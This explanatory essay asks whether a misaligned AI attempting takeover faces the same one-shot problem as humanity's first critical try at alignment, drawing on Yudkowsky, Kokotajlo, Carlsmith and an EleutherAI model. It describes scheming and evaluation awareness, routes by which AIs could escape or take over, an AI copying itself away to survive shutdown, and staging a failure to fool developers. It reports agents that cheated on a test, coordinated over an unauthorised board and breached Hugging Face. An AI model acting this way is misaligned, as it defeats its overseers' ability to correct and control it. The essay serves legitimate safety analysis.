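# Do humanity and a scheming AI face the same one-shot problem?

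## What the claim and the reply say

Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims and conduct match what its developers intend, even when the AI could get away with acting otherwise. Some researchers argue that humanity must align superhuman AI correctly on the first attempt that counts, because an AI with the wrong aims and enough power would prevent anyone from trying again. The best-known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that his pessimism has changed little since 2022 and that the *New York Times* recently called him "AI's prophet of doom".

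The latest long statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 4 May 2026. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. "Oneshotness" means allowing only one try, and a "curse", in the essay's half-joking vocabulary, is any feature of a project that makes it more prone to Murphy's law. Yudkowsky claims that "you only get one real shot at real ASI". He thinks experiments on weaker AIs will not teach people enough, though he does not deny that they teach something.

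In a comment on the essay, one reader asked whether the curse also applies to an unaligned AI attempting a takeover, and if not, why not. If it does, the reader suggested, the first takeover attempt would probably fail, which makes it hard to see how humanity's own problem could be one-shot. Several people replied, including one who compared the AI's task to beating a baby at chess.

The symmetry reply is that an AI attempting takeover faces a one-shot problem just as humanity does. Yudkowsky concludes from space probes, a fortified border and other human projects that people seldom foresee everything a new situation will do to a design, and that this does the most harm when they cannot go back and fix it. That lesson is not specific to humans, since an AI that has never taken over a world also has an untried plan. Anyone who accepts the lesson for developers therefore has to accept it for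 the AI as well, or else identify a difference that exempts the AI.

### What makes a problem one-shot

People in this debate use "one-shot" loosely, which caused a fair amount of the arguing in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. In one comment, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed splitting the idea in two.

A first try is an attempt that differs from all earlier ones in ways that matter to the result. This comes in degrees. Kokotajlo's example near one end is launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has yet crossed the Kármán line, the conventional edge of space about 100 kilometres up, so that vacuum, weightlessness and months of exposure are all new. Near the other end is a flight to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip and returned safely. The astronauts are different people, but that doesn't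 make the capsule more likely to fail.

A critical try is an attempt whose failure leaves no chance to try again. Kokotajlo defines it a little more loosely, as a try whose failure is already unacceptable, but the difference doesn't matter for extinction or permanent loss of control. A try can be critical without being worrying. Someone who sips from a newly bought bottle of water is making a critical try with respect to poison, since a lethal dose would leave no chance to learn from the mistake and try again. People don't worry about this because shop-bought water practically never contains poison and they have drunk hundreds of bottles like it. If the same water were in an unlabelled flask on a chemist's bench, the stakes would be the same, but the sip would be much closer to a first try, and a sensible person wouldn't take it.

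Conversely, a toaster of an entirely new design is a first try, but if it burns the bread, the engineer can build another.

A problem is one-shot if its solver has to succeed on an attempt that is both a first try and a critical try. Requiring both helps answer an objection from another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay. Extinction is always irreversible, so if "one-shot" means only that, it adds nothing to "extinction risk". The commenter offered an asteroid on course for Earth as a test case, and someone else replied that it depends on the plan. If there is time to send a mission, watch it miss and send another, the asteroid sets a deadline but no single mission is critical. A shield close to Earth would be critical, because nobody would find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Whether a try is critical therefore depends at least as much on how the danger is dealt with as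 on the danger itself, and the same will be true of the ways an AI might attempt takeover.

Yudkowsky mostly uses the word for the critical half, meaning that failure allows no second try. One commenter suggested that he distinguishes superintelligence from asteroid deflection because evidence gathered before the critical moment would come from conditions too different to be worth much. Yudkowsky rejected this, replying that war differs from ordinary policing because a country that falls does not get to try again, not because warfare changes much faster than crime. On his view, the novelty of the conditions is a further problem.

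### One try inside the other

Takeover means that one or more AIs permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it would succeed at takeover if it tried, and a set of AIs can have this advantage together even if none has it alone. Once an AI or set of AIs has it, people can no longer rely on their being unable to take over and must rely on their choosing not to. Humanity's try becomes critical at that point, and developers may not notice when they pass it.

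One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the crux was whether the AI is scheming, that is, hiding aims it knows its developers would reject so that it can pursue them later. If alignment fails and produces a schemer that wants power, humanity has a one-shot problem. If it produces an AI that games its tests or behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations, the failure need not be fatal, and people can presumably see it and repair it. This seems roughly right, though Kokotajlo describes a case in between. An AI might follow its instructions sincerely throughout testing, with nothing to hide, and then change its mind once it is running a research programme alongside many copies of itself and meeting new ideas and arguments every hour.

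The AI's try sits inside humanity's. An AI gets as far as attempting takeover only if the attempt to align it has already failed, and people lose control for good only if the AI then succeeds. In probabilities:

P(takeover) = P(a misaligned AI makes an attempt) × P(the attempt succeeds, given that the AI makes it)

The argument from oneshotness, as applied to developers, raises the estimated probability of misalignment. The symmetry reply, if it works, lowers the estimated probability that a misaligned AI would take over. A person could therefore accept both without contradiction and conclude that misalignment is likely but takeover is less so.

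However, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage succeeds by definition if it tries, so arguments about unrehearsed plans don't apply to it. The symmetry reply can still change how likely it is that the AI making the first attempt has such an advantage, since it might only believe it does, or be gambling.

### The weak form and the strong form

In its weak form, the reply is only that both sides face the difficulty, so we can infer little from it about who wins. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that attack and defence in a war are both one-shot, yet one side can and often does succeed. In 1940, for example, France had one try at holding off Germany and Germany had one try at getting past the French defences, and Germany succeeded. Another commenter added that a single contest between two intelligent players pushes the odds towards 50%, while a best-of-five series pushes them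 away from it, presumably because luck matters more in a single game.

The reply is a reason to be somewhat less confident about whichever side one expected to win, but it doesn't help determine which side is more likely to win. It is also consistent with humanity having a one-shot problem, and a 50% chance of permanently losing control of the future would still be terrible.

The strong form is that if unrehearsed ventures usually fail, then takeover usually fails too. The reader who had asked the original question argued for something like this when the comparison with chess came up. A chess player can check a plan entirely by computation, the reader said, but human society is full of feedback loops that nobody understands well, many of them nonlinear and some irrational. The first AI to attempt takeover would almost certainly not be capable enough to predict how people would react to each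 of its moves, and it would have no experimental data to go on ("fiction doesn't count"). The reader thought this arguably put the AI in a worse position than the engineers and generals in Yudkowsky's examples.

*Contra EY*, an earlier essay whose title uses Yudkowsky's initials, makes the same complaint. It targets a scenario in which an AI designs solar-powered, self-replicating bacteria, sends the blueprints to unsuspecting protein-printing companies and rapidly takes over the world. Human inventors need a great deal of trial and error to get new things working, and *Contra EY* argues that the scenario depends on an unstated assumption that the AI wouldn't need it.

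The weak form treats takeover as a contest, while the strong form treats it as an engineering problem. The commenter who brought up war made a related distinction. A side can win a war despite its mistakes if the other side makes worse ones. A space probe has to survive heat, vibration, radiation and vacuum, and it has no opponent whose mistakes could help it. If takeover is like a war, somebody will probably win it. If it is like a probe, it can fail even if nobody does anything clever to stop it. A real attempt would presumably involve both, since the AI would have to outmanoeuvre people and also get untested machinery or organisms to work in the world.

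Estimates of how often unrehearsed ventures fail vary widely. A former aerospace engineer commenting under Yudkowsky's essay said that roughly half of the cubesats launched through about 2009 either never made contact or fell silent within days. Cubesats are very small satellites that universities and others build from off-the-shelf parts. The same commenter guessed that a smart and well-funded but hopelessly naive team would have about a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on another world at the first attempt. Kokotajlo guesses that humanity would have about a two-in-three chance of success with AI if the only problems were a single critical first try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. Kokotajlo's actual estimate is an 80% or 90% chance of failure if companies go on racing, which also accounts for several critical tries in a row, poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy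 and, above all, the race itself.

Apart from the cubesat record, these numbers are guesses. They range from well under one per cent to about two thirds, even though every one concerns a venture with little or no chance of repair. Having only one try evidently does not determine the odds by itself. The odds also depend heavily on how hard the task is and how well prepared the people (or the AI) are. The strong form therefore also needs an argument that takeover is hard for the particular AI that first attempts it, and the absence of data on past takeovers provides only part of that argument.

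If it does hold, the lesson about untried designs still stands, but it applies to the AI as well. Humanity's first attempt to align a powerful AI would still probably fail, but so would the AI's attempt at takeover. Provided that the takeover attempt did no irreparable damage, people would survive their mistake and could try again, so the mistake would not be critical. This is the contradiction the reader had in mind. It removes only the critical half of the one-shot problem, and only for the first attempt. It doesn't cover a later AI that is more capable and perhaps better informed about what went wrong.

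### Where the two sides might differ

The AI in this argument is less hypothetical than it used to be. At the end of 2026, the leading models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, individually or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them, so they already help make their successors. None of this amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, but methods for aligning and monitoring such systems remain imperfect, and the companies have stronger models than those they have released.

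Whether the symmetry holds depends on how alike the two positions are in opportunities to practice, information, timing, and the cost of failure. Developers can experiment on weaker AIs for years, though what they learn may not carry over to a stronger one. An AI has no earlier takeovers to study, but it may be able to rehearse parts of one. Developers can copy a model and look inside it, while the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including some about how people test AIs. A patient AI might wait for a good moment, unless it expects its developers to retrain or replace it first. What it would lose by moving too early may also be very different from what everyone else would lose if developers trusted it too soon.

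## Why humanity is said to have only one critical try at alignment

The argument that developers get only one critical try at alignment has four premises:

1. At some point an AI, or a set of AIs, will be able to disempower humanity.
2. If that happens, nobody will be able to undo it.
3. Conditions at that point will differ, in ways that matter to the result, from those of every earlier test.
4. Alignment is hard enough that methods which have worked only in other conditions will probably fail.

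Humanity faces a critical try if AIs become able to take over and a takeover would be permanent. It is also a first try, because the conditions are new. How likely people are to fail is a separate question that depends on how hard alignment is. Much of the debate under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is between people who agree that a critical try is coming but disagree about how well work on weaker AIs can prepare anyone for it.

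### From *AGI Ruin* to *Irretrievability*

Yudkowsky gave most of the argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Point 3 is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence.

The list gives several examples of dangerous AIs. One could design molecular machinery and pay an unsuspecting person to mix the ingredients. Another could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. A third could manipulate people as if they were machinery, and would be dangerous as soon as it could exchange messages with them.

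Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, he expected them to find out within a century which ideas worked. But he worried that many problems would not show up in weaker AIs in time. For instance, an AI can deceive its developers about its aims only once it is fairly capable. If that problem appears about as early as the average one, roughly half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear even later. He more or less admitted that this was a guess from ignorance, but it explains why he expected weaker AIs to be such a poor guide.

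The 2026 essay relies on probes and wars where the 2022 list relied on molecular machinery. Yudkowsky has also moved the threshold slightly, to the point where there is enough machine capability in the world to kill everyone if it turned against them, whether or not it all belongs to one AI. He disowns two claims that he says people read into the older phrase: that nobody can learn anything beforehand, and that a superintelligence would win instantly. The newer version commits him to less about how a takeover would go, but it depends more on the comparison with other kinds of engineering.

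### Viking 1 and Mars Observer

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been running on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. Its designers had foreseen that such problems might arise and had made its software changeable by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers on Earth sent an update to keep the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive transmissions, so the engineers could not send a correction. They tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

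Yudkowsky takes this to show that having a clever way to repair a distant probe doesn't bring the probe any closer. If the fault is in the means of repair itself, the engineers are no better off than they would be without it. He compares the means of repair to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't make it any lighter.

For AI, the means of repair would be the tools that developers use to monitor, retrain and shut down a model. The comparison with Viking may understate the problem, since a scheming AI would have a reason to disable those tools, while Viking's engineers made a mistake. But Viking is weak evidence about first tries, because the landing succeeded and the lander worked for years before a patch ended the mission.

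Mars Observer is the better example of novelty. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. As Yudkowsky tells it, investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted.

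NASA had flown earlier probes, tested the hardware in conditions meant to resemble space, and spent years planning this mission. It also knew the relevant physics essentially exactly. But no test on Earth could reproduce a slow leak over eleven months without gravity. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test or learn something and those in which they use it. Distribution shift also undermines statistical guarantees. A thousand successful trials in a vacuum chamber support a confident prediction about the next trial in the chamber, but a much less confident one about a flight to Mars.

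Yudkowsky thinks the shift is unavoidable with AI, because in any test that people can be sure of surviving, the AI cannot kill everyone, and it knows this if it reasons well. He compares such a test to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may return the ten dollars because the amount isn't worth stealing.

He chose both missions because they failed, so they can't show how often such projects fail, and he grants that most probes built by serious engineers succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, cites the moon landing as a case of people getting something complicated right the first time. They usually manage this by working in lower-stakes conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. Carlsmith thinks the core worry about AI is that developers won't be able to do the same, and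 points out that this is separate from the claim that they get only one critical try.

Whether they can depends partly on how well they understand what they are building. Nobody can explain the inner workings of a large AI model in nearly as much detail as a NASA engineer can explain a valve. Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to build a highly contagious virus that safely stops people from ageing. The engineer would refuse, because NASA's methods are for taking an idea that should work for well-understood reasons and making it work in practice. They don't help without such an idea, and he thinks nobody has one for superintelligence.

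One commenter who broadly agrees with Yudkowsky said that the essay hardly discusses how hard alignment is, although this seems to be a major point of disagreement. That looks right, since the essay mostly refers readers to *AGI Ruin* for the specific obstacles. A reader who found that 2022 list unconvincing gets little new reason to think failure is likely. The probes do give that reader a reason to think that confidence before launch is less reliable than it feels.

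### What would be new about the critical moment

Kokotajlo's comment on the essay separates first tries from critical ones and describes the moment Kokotajlo has in mind. At that moment, some powerful AI or set of AIs, perhaps including the ones that monitor the others, could scheme against the developers and take over the company, then the world. It has to do good alignment research and report it honestly instead. Kokotajlo then asks how this moment would differ from every earlier test, since that determines how much of a first try it is.

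Some differences would be mundane. The new AI will probably have a different architecture or training process. Companies usually change several things at once. They test many possible improvements a little, combine them, try the combination at a small scale and then build the large version. In rocketry, fairly minor design changes have caused major failures that nobody foresaw.

A capable AI may have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, which has no equivalent in rocketry. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 in tests and 0 only when live astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code. Passing any number of tests would be little evidence that the capsule would work with astronauts aboard.

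Kokotajlo compares an AI that sincerely changes its mind after testing to a car that is run for a day in the workshop and then driven for ten years in Texas dust and Canadian snow.

Kokotajlo also expects more than one critical first try. Each generation of AI will help build and test the next, so a well-aligned generation can still produce a misaligned successor, and making the successor smarter will probably be easier than making it reliably aligned. The critical tries end once a generation finds an alignment method that works for all later ones. Until then, developers have to get every try right, which is harder than getting one right.

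### Making the try less new or less critical

A critical first try is dangerous because it is both critical and first, so removing either property would help. To make it less of a first try, Kokotajlo suggests running many tests in situations very like the one that matters, and using good techniques to keep the AI from recognising them as tests. To make it less critical, developers could add layers of monitoring and redundancy, so that one failure is not a catastrophe. They could also offer AIs something they value in return for cooperating, so that a misaligned AI has less to gain from attempting takeover.

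Another person who replied in the same discussion puts much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because it might reveal a failure while people can still stop it. A try that people can abort in time isn't critical yet. One commenter argued that an abortable situation could serve as practice if it were similar enough to the later critical one, in which case the critical try would no longer be the first of its kind.

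Some commenters doubt all of this. One had seen no technique that prevents evaluation awareness very well, even in current models, and expected the problem to get worse. Another responded to the point about interpretability by asking what good it does to detect a misaligned AI if the company then carries on because a competitor would otherwise catch up.

Kokotajlo has a similar worry about time. A company might pause for a month of extra testing, but Kokotajlo doesn't believe one would pause for a year when AI research is about to speed up enormously. In several war games at the AI Futures Project, the simulated AIs told their chief executives that they needed more time to reliably align the next generation of AIs, and the chief executives overruled them.

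Yudkowsky would presumably say that each added layer is like another wing on an aeroplane, which helps hold the plane up but doesn't remove its weight. That is fair, though most aeroplanes land safely. The comparison is a reason to remember what happens if the layers fail, but it doesn't show how often they would.

### Which AIs would be able to take over

The argument so far assumes that some AI will be in a position to take over, a premise Carlsmith examines. He too places the first critical try at the point where AIs first have a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks they could gain this advantage in four ways, some of which people may be able to prevent.

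An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. Most stories about AI takeover involve this kind of advantage. Carlsmith does not think it is inevitable that an AI will gain one, and thinks people should try to prevent it. To do so, they would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single AI, by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. This would be difficult if one AI started far ahead of the others, or could gain power very quickly by copying and improving itself.

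Keeping one powerful AI in check may require other powerful AIs. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might require superintelligent cyberdefence, and an AI whose work people cannot follow might need another AI to supervise it. These AIs and the one they keep in check could then have a *coordination* advantage, meaning that they are able to work together and would succeed if they did. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid.

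People could try to prevent it by relying less on AI guards and more on tools whose properties they can check for themselves, or on AIs that don't pursue goals of their own. They could also deny AIs any unmonitored channel for making plans. Carlsmith thinks this last idea is neglected and may work on AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but expects it to be difficult with much more capable ones.

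AIs might also disempower people without cooperating. Carlsmith uses the term *short-term correlation* advantage for cases where people would lose control if enough AIs each sought power within a short period. A war or natural disaster could give many AIs the same opportunity at once, or one AI's revolt could prompt others to join in before it failed. Cutting off communication between AIs would not be enough to prevent this.

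With a *long-term correlation* advantage, the attempts could be much further apart. One AI might escape and copy itself across server farms in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later with no information about the first. Where this advantage exists, it is more worrying than the short-term kind, because failures can cause disaster even when they are more spread out. But it is also easier to avoid, because people have more time to deal with each escape before the next.

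If Carlsmith is right, the premise is far more plausible for sets of AIs than for any single AI. The difference affects the odds of a takeover, because a set can take over only if enough of its members go wrong at around the same time. How much protection that gives depends on how independent the members are. Many copies of one model would give very little, because they would all share any flaw from training.

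Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to strike a bargain with one another that leaves humanity out, whatever legal order people had set up for them. He adds that people would also get only one chance at a plan to have AIs restrain one another, because if the whole plan fails, everyone is dead. That seems true of a complete failure. Carlsmith's distinctions help to work out whether the plan could fail partially, in a way that people would survive and learn from.

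One commenter, who expects people to hand over most alignment work to AIs, listed three candidates for the critical try: the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, the handover as a whole, and the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build. These could be years apart, and people might play very little part in the last one.

### Does "one-shot" add anything to "irreversible"?

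The commenter who objected that every extinction is irreversible also asked what counts as a first try. If deflecting a small asteroid counts as a first try before a large one arrives, then the large one isn't a one-shot problem, which seems wrong. By the same logic, humanity's first try at surviving AI was in 2019, with OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. The commenter also asked whether there is any extinction risk that wouldn't be called a one-shot problem, and offered global warming and a population of genetically engineered, highly intelligent psychopaths as further test cases.

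Several people answered by asking whether a failed attempt would rule out another. By that test, global warming is mostly not one-shot. If one policy fails, governments can try another, though their time is limited and some large-scale climate engineering might be irreversible. The case of engineered humans is closer to that of AI. If the first generation turned out ruthless as well as clever, they would gain influence over the laws and the engineering programme, and might prefer successors like themselves.

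On the question about GPT-2, another commenter argued that the number of earlier tries matters less than how similar they were to the current one. Suppose people see a lethal asteroid ten years ahead and destroy it with nuclear weapons. The next asteroid gives only six months' warning, and the one after that is too big to destroy with all the nuclear weapons in the world. Each of these later asteroids could be a one-shot problem despite the earlier successes, because each poses a crucial difficulty that the last did not.

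Several teams can try to deflect the same asteroid, and the world survives if any of them succeeds. But if several teams are trying to build a safe superintelligence, the fastest one determines the outcome, as one commenter pointed out. Adding teams may therefore just make them rush.

So the label means more than "irreversible": the thing people build to solve the problem could be what stops them from trying again. The objection still has some force against treating the label alone as a reason for alarm, because a try can be critical and still be very unlikely to fail, as with the sip of bottled water.

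### Control lost by degrees

People might also keep or lose control gradually, with no single decisive try. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a mathematical model of this in 2026. EleutherAI uses it to estimate how much of AI's part of the labour of building new AI will be "uncooperative". Work is uncooperative if sufficiently thorough later audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce similar misbehaviour in the next generation. For example, an AI might quietly make its successor harder to oversee.

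Uncooperative labour has two sources. People and cooperative AIs produce some of it by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and uncooperative AIs produce more of it by shaping their successors. Developers catch and fix some of both. In simplified form:

new uncooperative labour = (1 − fraction caught and fixed) × (leakage + self-propagation)

The uncooperative share of all AI labour moves towards the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour, and it moves faster when new models replace old ones more quickly. Meanwhile, people and cooperative AIs improve the monitoring, uncooperative AIs develop ways around it, and spreading automation makes everything harder to monitor. EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour, so if that labour grew faster, the same changes would take fewer months.

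The starting values are rough. EleutherAI estimates from tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind that observers currently see misbehaviour in about 2.5% of cases. It assumes that they miss as much as they see, which gives a true share of 5%. It also assumes that leakage stays at about 6% and that uncooperative AIs propagate themselves exactly as well as cooperative ones. It treats a unit of uncooperative labour as twice as effective at evading monitors as a unit of cooperative labour is at improving them.

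On these figures, developers catch and fix about 28% of misbehaviour. Leakage alone would therefore keep the uncooperative share near 5% (0.72 × 0.062 ≈ 4.5%). Self-propagation and evasion raise it to about 25% in the long run. EleutherAI treats anything over 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour starts contributing as much to AI progress as human labour.

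When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random from plausible ranges, 35% of the resulting worlds ended well. The central case would also fall below 10% if leakage were about half the estimate, or if developers roughly tripled their monitoring effort.

In EleutherAI's model, nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour, and no discrete handover decides whether people keep control. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is partly because the model uses smooth equations and constant leakage. A sudden jump in leakage makes the failure abrupt. EleutherAI tested this using *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group in which one generation of AI is far more misaligned than the last. It modelled the change as a leakage rate of 90%, and uncooperative AIs had taken over almost completely by the time AI labour reached a hundred times human labour. The finding that control is lost gradually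 therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that alignment doesn't suddenly get harder, which Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo dispute.

Another assumption may make the central result too pessimistic. EleutherAI counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating. Most of it isn't, but EleutherAI expects that to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the long-run share would be around 1.5%.

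Even a gradual loss of control could leave humanity with only one critical try. Yudkowsky points out that Mars Observer travelled toward Mars gradually, and NASA still lost it. He also describes an athletic shoe start-up whose designers can make many bad shoes before a good one, but which gets only one run at commercial success because the money or the patience eventually runs out. Similarly, developers might correct hundreds of small failures and still get only one attempt at keeping control through the whole transition. EleutherAI is trying to estimate things like how much those corrections would improve their chances.

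The model can't show whether a decisive moment would come later. A decisive strategic advantage would most likely arise once the uncooperative share is large, and EleutherAI warns that the model is unreliable at that point because it leaves out the possibility that uncooperative AIs would fight openly or that alarmed developers would shift resources into safety.

Developers could approach and pass the last point at which recovery is possible without seeing anything unusual. Observed misbehaviour usually rises on the bad paths, but for every good path in EleutherAI's sample, there is a bad path on which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's level indefinitely.

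## Whether a failed takeover attempt would end the AI's chances

According to the symmetry reply, the AI gets only one attempt at takeover. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay doubted this. One wrote that an AI whose first attempt fails may get many more, depending on how visible the failure was and how well the AI had hedged. Suppose an AI releases a pathogen that worked in simulation but doesn't work in the world. It can try something else if nobody notices, and even if people do notice, it may already have copied itself somewhere they can't find.

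Another commenter thought this was nearly right and guessed that an AI would get between 10 and 1,000 tries, which they thought was far fewer than people often assume. Neither commenter said exactly what they were counting, and the answer depends a good deal on what "the AI" refers to.

### Who the player is

"The AI" could mean one running copy of a model. A company may run thousands of copies at once, each with its own task. Anyone with the right access can shut one down immediately, but if the other copies have the same aims, this hardly affects the chance that those aims will be achieved.

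"The AI" could mean one trained model, which is the set of numbers, or weights, that training produces and every copy runs on. The symmetry reply is strongest here, because a model caught attempting takeover cannot try again if the developer deletes its weights everywhere.

A company will probably train its next model with much the same data and methods, though, so that model may have the same flaw. If "the AI" means the whole family of related models, deleting one doesn't change the process that produced it.

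Finally, "the AI" could mean every misaligned AI that will ever exist. Humanity has to survive all of them, but they aren't a player in the ordinary sense, since nobody plans for the group and its members may want incompatible things.

A failed attempt can therefore end one model's chances without ending those of scheming AIs as a class. Suppose a model wants as much of the world's computing power as possible devoted to proving theorems, and its developers catch it and delete it. Ten years later, an unrelated model takes over and uses that computing power for something else. Humans have lost control, but the first model had only one try at its goal and gains nothing from the later takeover.

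The symmetry reply is correct about many individual AIs, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because humanity's survival depends on the odds across all AIs rather than the odds facing any one of them.

Differences between AIs' aims can also help people. Almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, but a misaligned AI doesn't necessarily gain when another AI takes over, and it might even help people stop a rival. Whether later AIs would largely share the first one's aims is an open question, and it also affects how early an AI would choose to act. Models from one company's training process might share many aims, and models from different companies perhaps far fewer.

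Takeover attempts can add up even when the AIs have different aims. Carlsmith's long-term correlation case, in which AIs escape months apart, requires only that people fail to undo one escape before the next, so the AIs don't need to share a plan. A failed takeover attempt that leaves a copy of the AI loose still makes the world more dangerous.

### What would make a failure final

The obvious response to a failed attempt is to switch the model off. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* considers what this would have involved for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 service, so it would have had to agree to a shutdown and carry it out too. Both companies probably also had copies running in experimental services that nobody had fully catalogued. A shutdown can also be reversed by accident. In 2016 Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours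 after release, because Twitter users had taught it to produce offensive messages, and a week later someone accidentally switched it back on.

Tay wasn't trying to survive. A model that was would presumably have sent copies elsewhere before anyone moved against it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* opens with a scenario exercise in Washington whose outcome depended on this, with players including well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players responded about as firmly as anyone could hope, by unplugging the servers in every country. But the lockdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and expand its power.

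That is a game, and its ending reflects what the players believed about superintelligence, so it doesn't show how likely the outcome is. The delay is more useful, because even players who had decided to stop the AI needed months to do it, and whether a shutdown is final depends on what the AI can do in that time.

Retraining could also end the danger from the model by changing its aims. But it might instead teach the model to hide those aims better, or to attempt only what it won't be caught doing. Developers would have trouble telling these outcomes apart, because the model would behave well in tests either way. Deleting the model is safer, but the next model could still be dangerous.

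For one AI's failure to end the chances of every AI that might attempt takeover, people would have to stop building such AIs until they knew how to align them. The halt would have to last, cover every country able to train such models, and deal with models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall every downloaded copy. If the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, the halt gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts.

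### Whether a failure would unite people

Optimists first point to warning shots, which are failed or limited harmful acts by an AI that alert people to a larger danger. Governments find it much easier to respond to something that has happened than to something researchers have only described. A visible takeover attempt would also give rival companies and countries a common enemy. Developers would have a real case to study, and Carlsmith lists catching AIs in the attempt among the ways people can learn before a fatal failure.

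The commenter who compared takeover to war, apparently the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, is "very skeptical" that a failed attempt would durably prevent later ones. The commenter doesn't give a reason, but a plausible one is that people's fear would fade while the commercial and military incentives to build powerful AI remained. Preventing later attempts would also require people to agree on what the failure meant, and some would conclude that AI is too dangerous to build while others would conclude that the safeguards had worked.

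The reader who first asked whether oneshotness applies to an AI thought people's response to a failed takeover attempt would depend on how many people it killed. An attempt that killed dozens or more would probably act as a fire alarm, though perhaps too late, but one that killed nobody probably wouldn't. This suggests that failed attempts are most useful to humanity when they do visible harm first, because people would have less reason to act if the AI failed early and quietly.

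The same reader worried most about a run of clumsy failures. In the first few, the AIs can't get out of the company, and the company covers it up. In later ones, the AIs get out, but people shut them down before anyone is hurt. The companies call this a cybersecurity problem, spend money on it and appear to solve it. By then the public has stopped believing that misaligned AIs can do serious harm, while later AIs have learned from the record of failed attempts how to do better.

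A capable AI could stage a failure. If it let developers catch it in a way that made a weak safety technique look effective, they might rely on that technique for a stronger model. This seems less likely than an ordinary mistake, because the AI would have to predict accurately what people will conclude. But this possibility means that a failed attempt is not always good evidence that the technique that seemed to stop it works.

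The *AI 2027* scenario has two endings, which split after the company discovers that its model Agent-4 has been working against it. In one, the company keeps using the model and the AIs eventually take over. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control. Kokotajlo's group wrote both endings, so they are only evidence that its members think the response to a failure could be decisive. There was little other evidence on this question until 2026.

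### How people responded in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt studied the agents with two staff members of the evaluation group METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

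The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*), not to take over. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not run amok but had cheated to do a task it was given. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* similarly attributes the break-in to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The incident is therefore very weak evidence of how a real takeover attempt would go. It is better evidence of how people behave after AI agents do something serious that nobody told them to do.

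The Hugging Face breach is also evidence of how AI developers behave before a large failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' message board was wiped and then reappeared. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. People inside OpenAI had therefore seen several smaller failures before the one in July, which outsiders would have counted as the only one.

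The LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation* quotes an agent that judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and took no part. This suggests that "the AI" in an incident like this can be several agents that behave differently, which gives developers more chances to learn of a plot if one of the agents reports it. OpenAI was testing several models, however, so the two agents may not have been copies of the same one.

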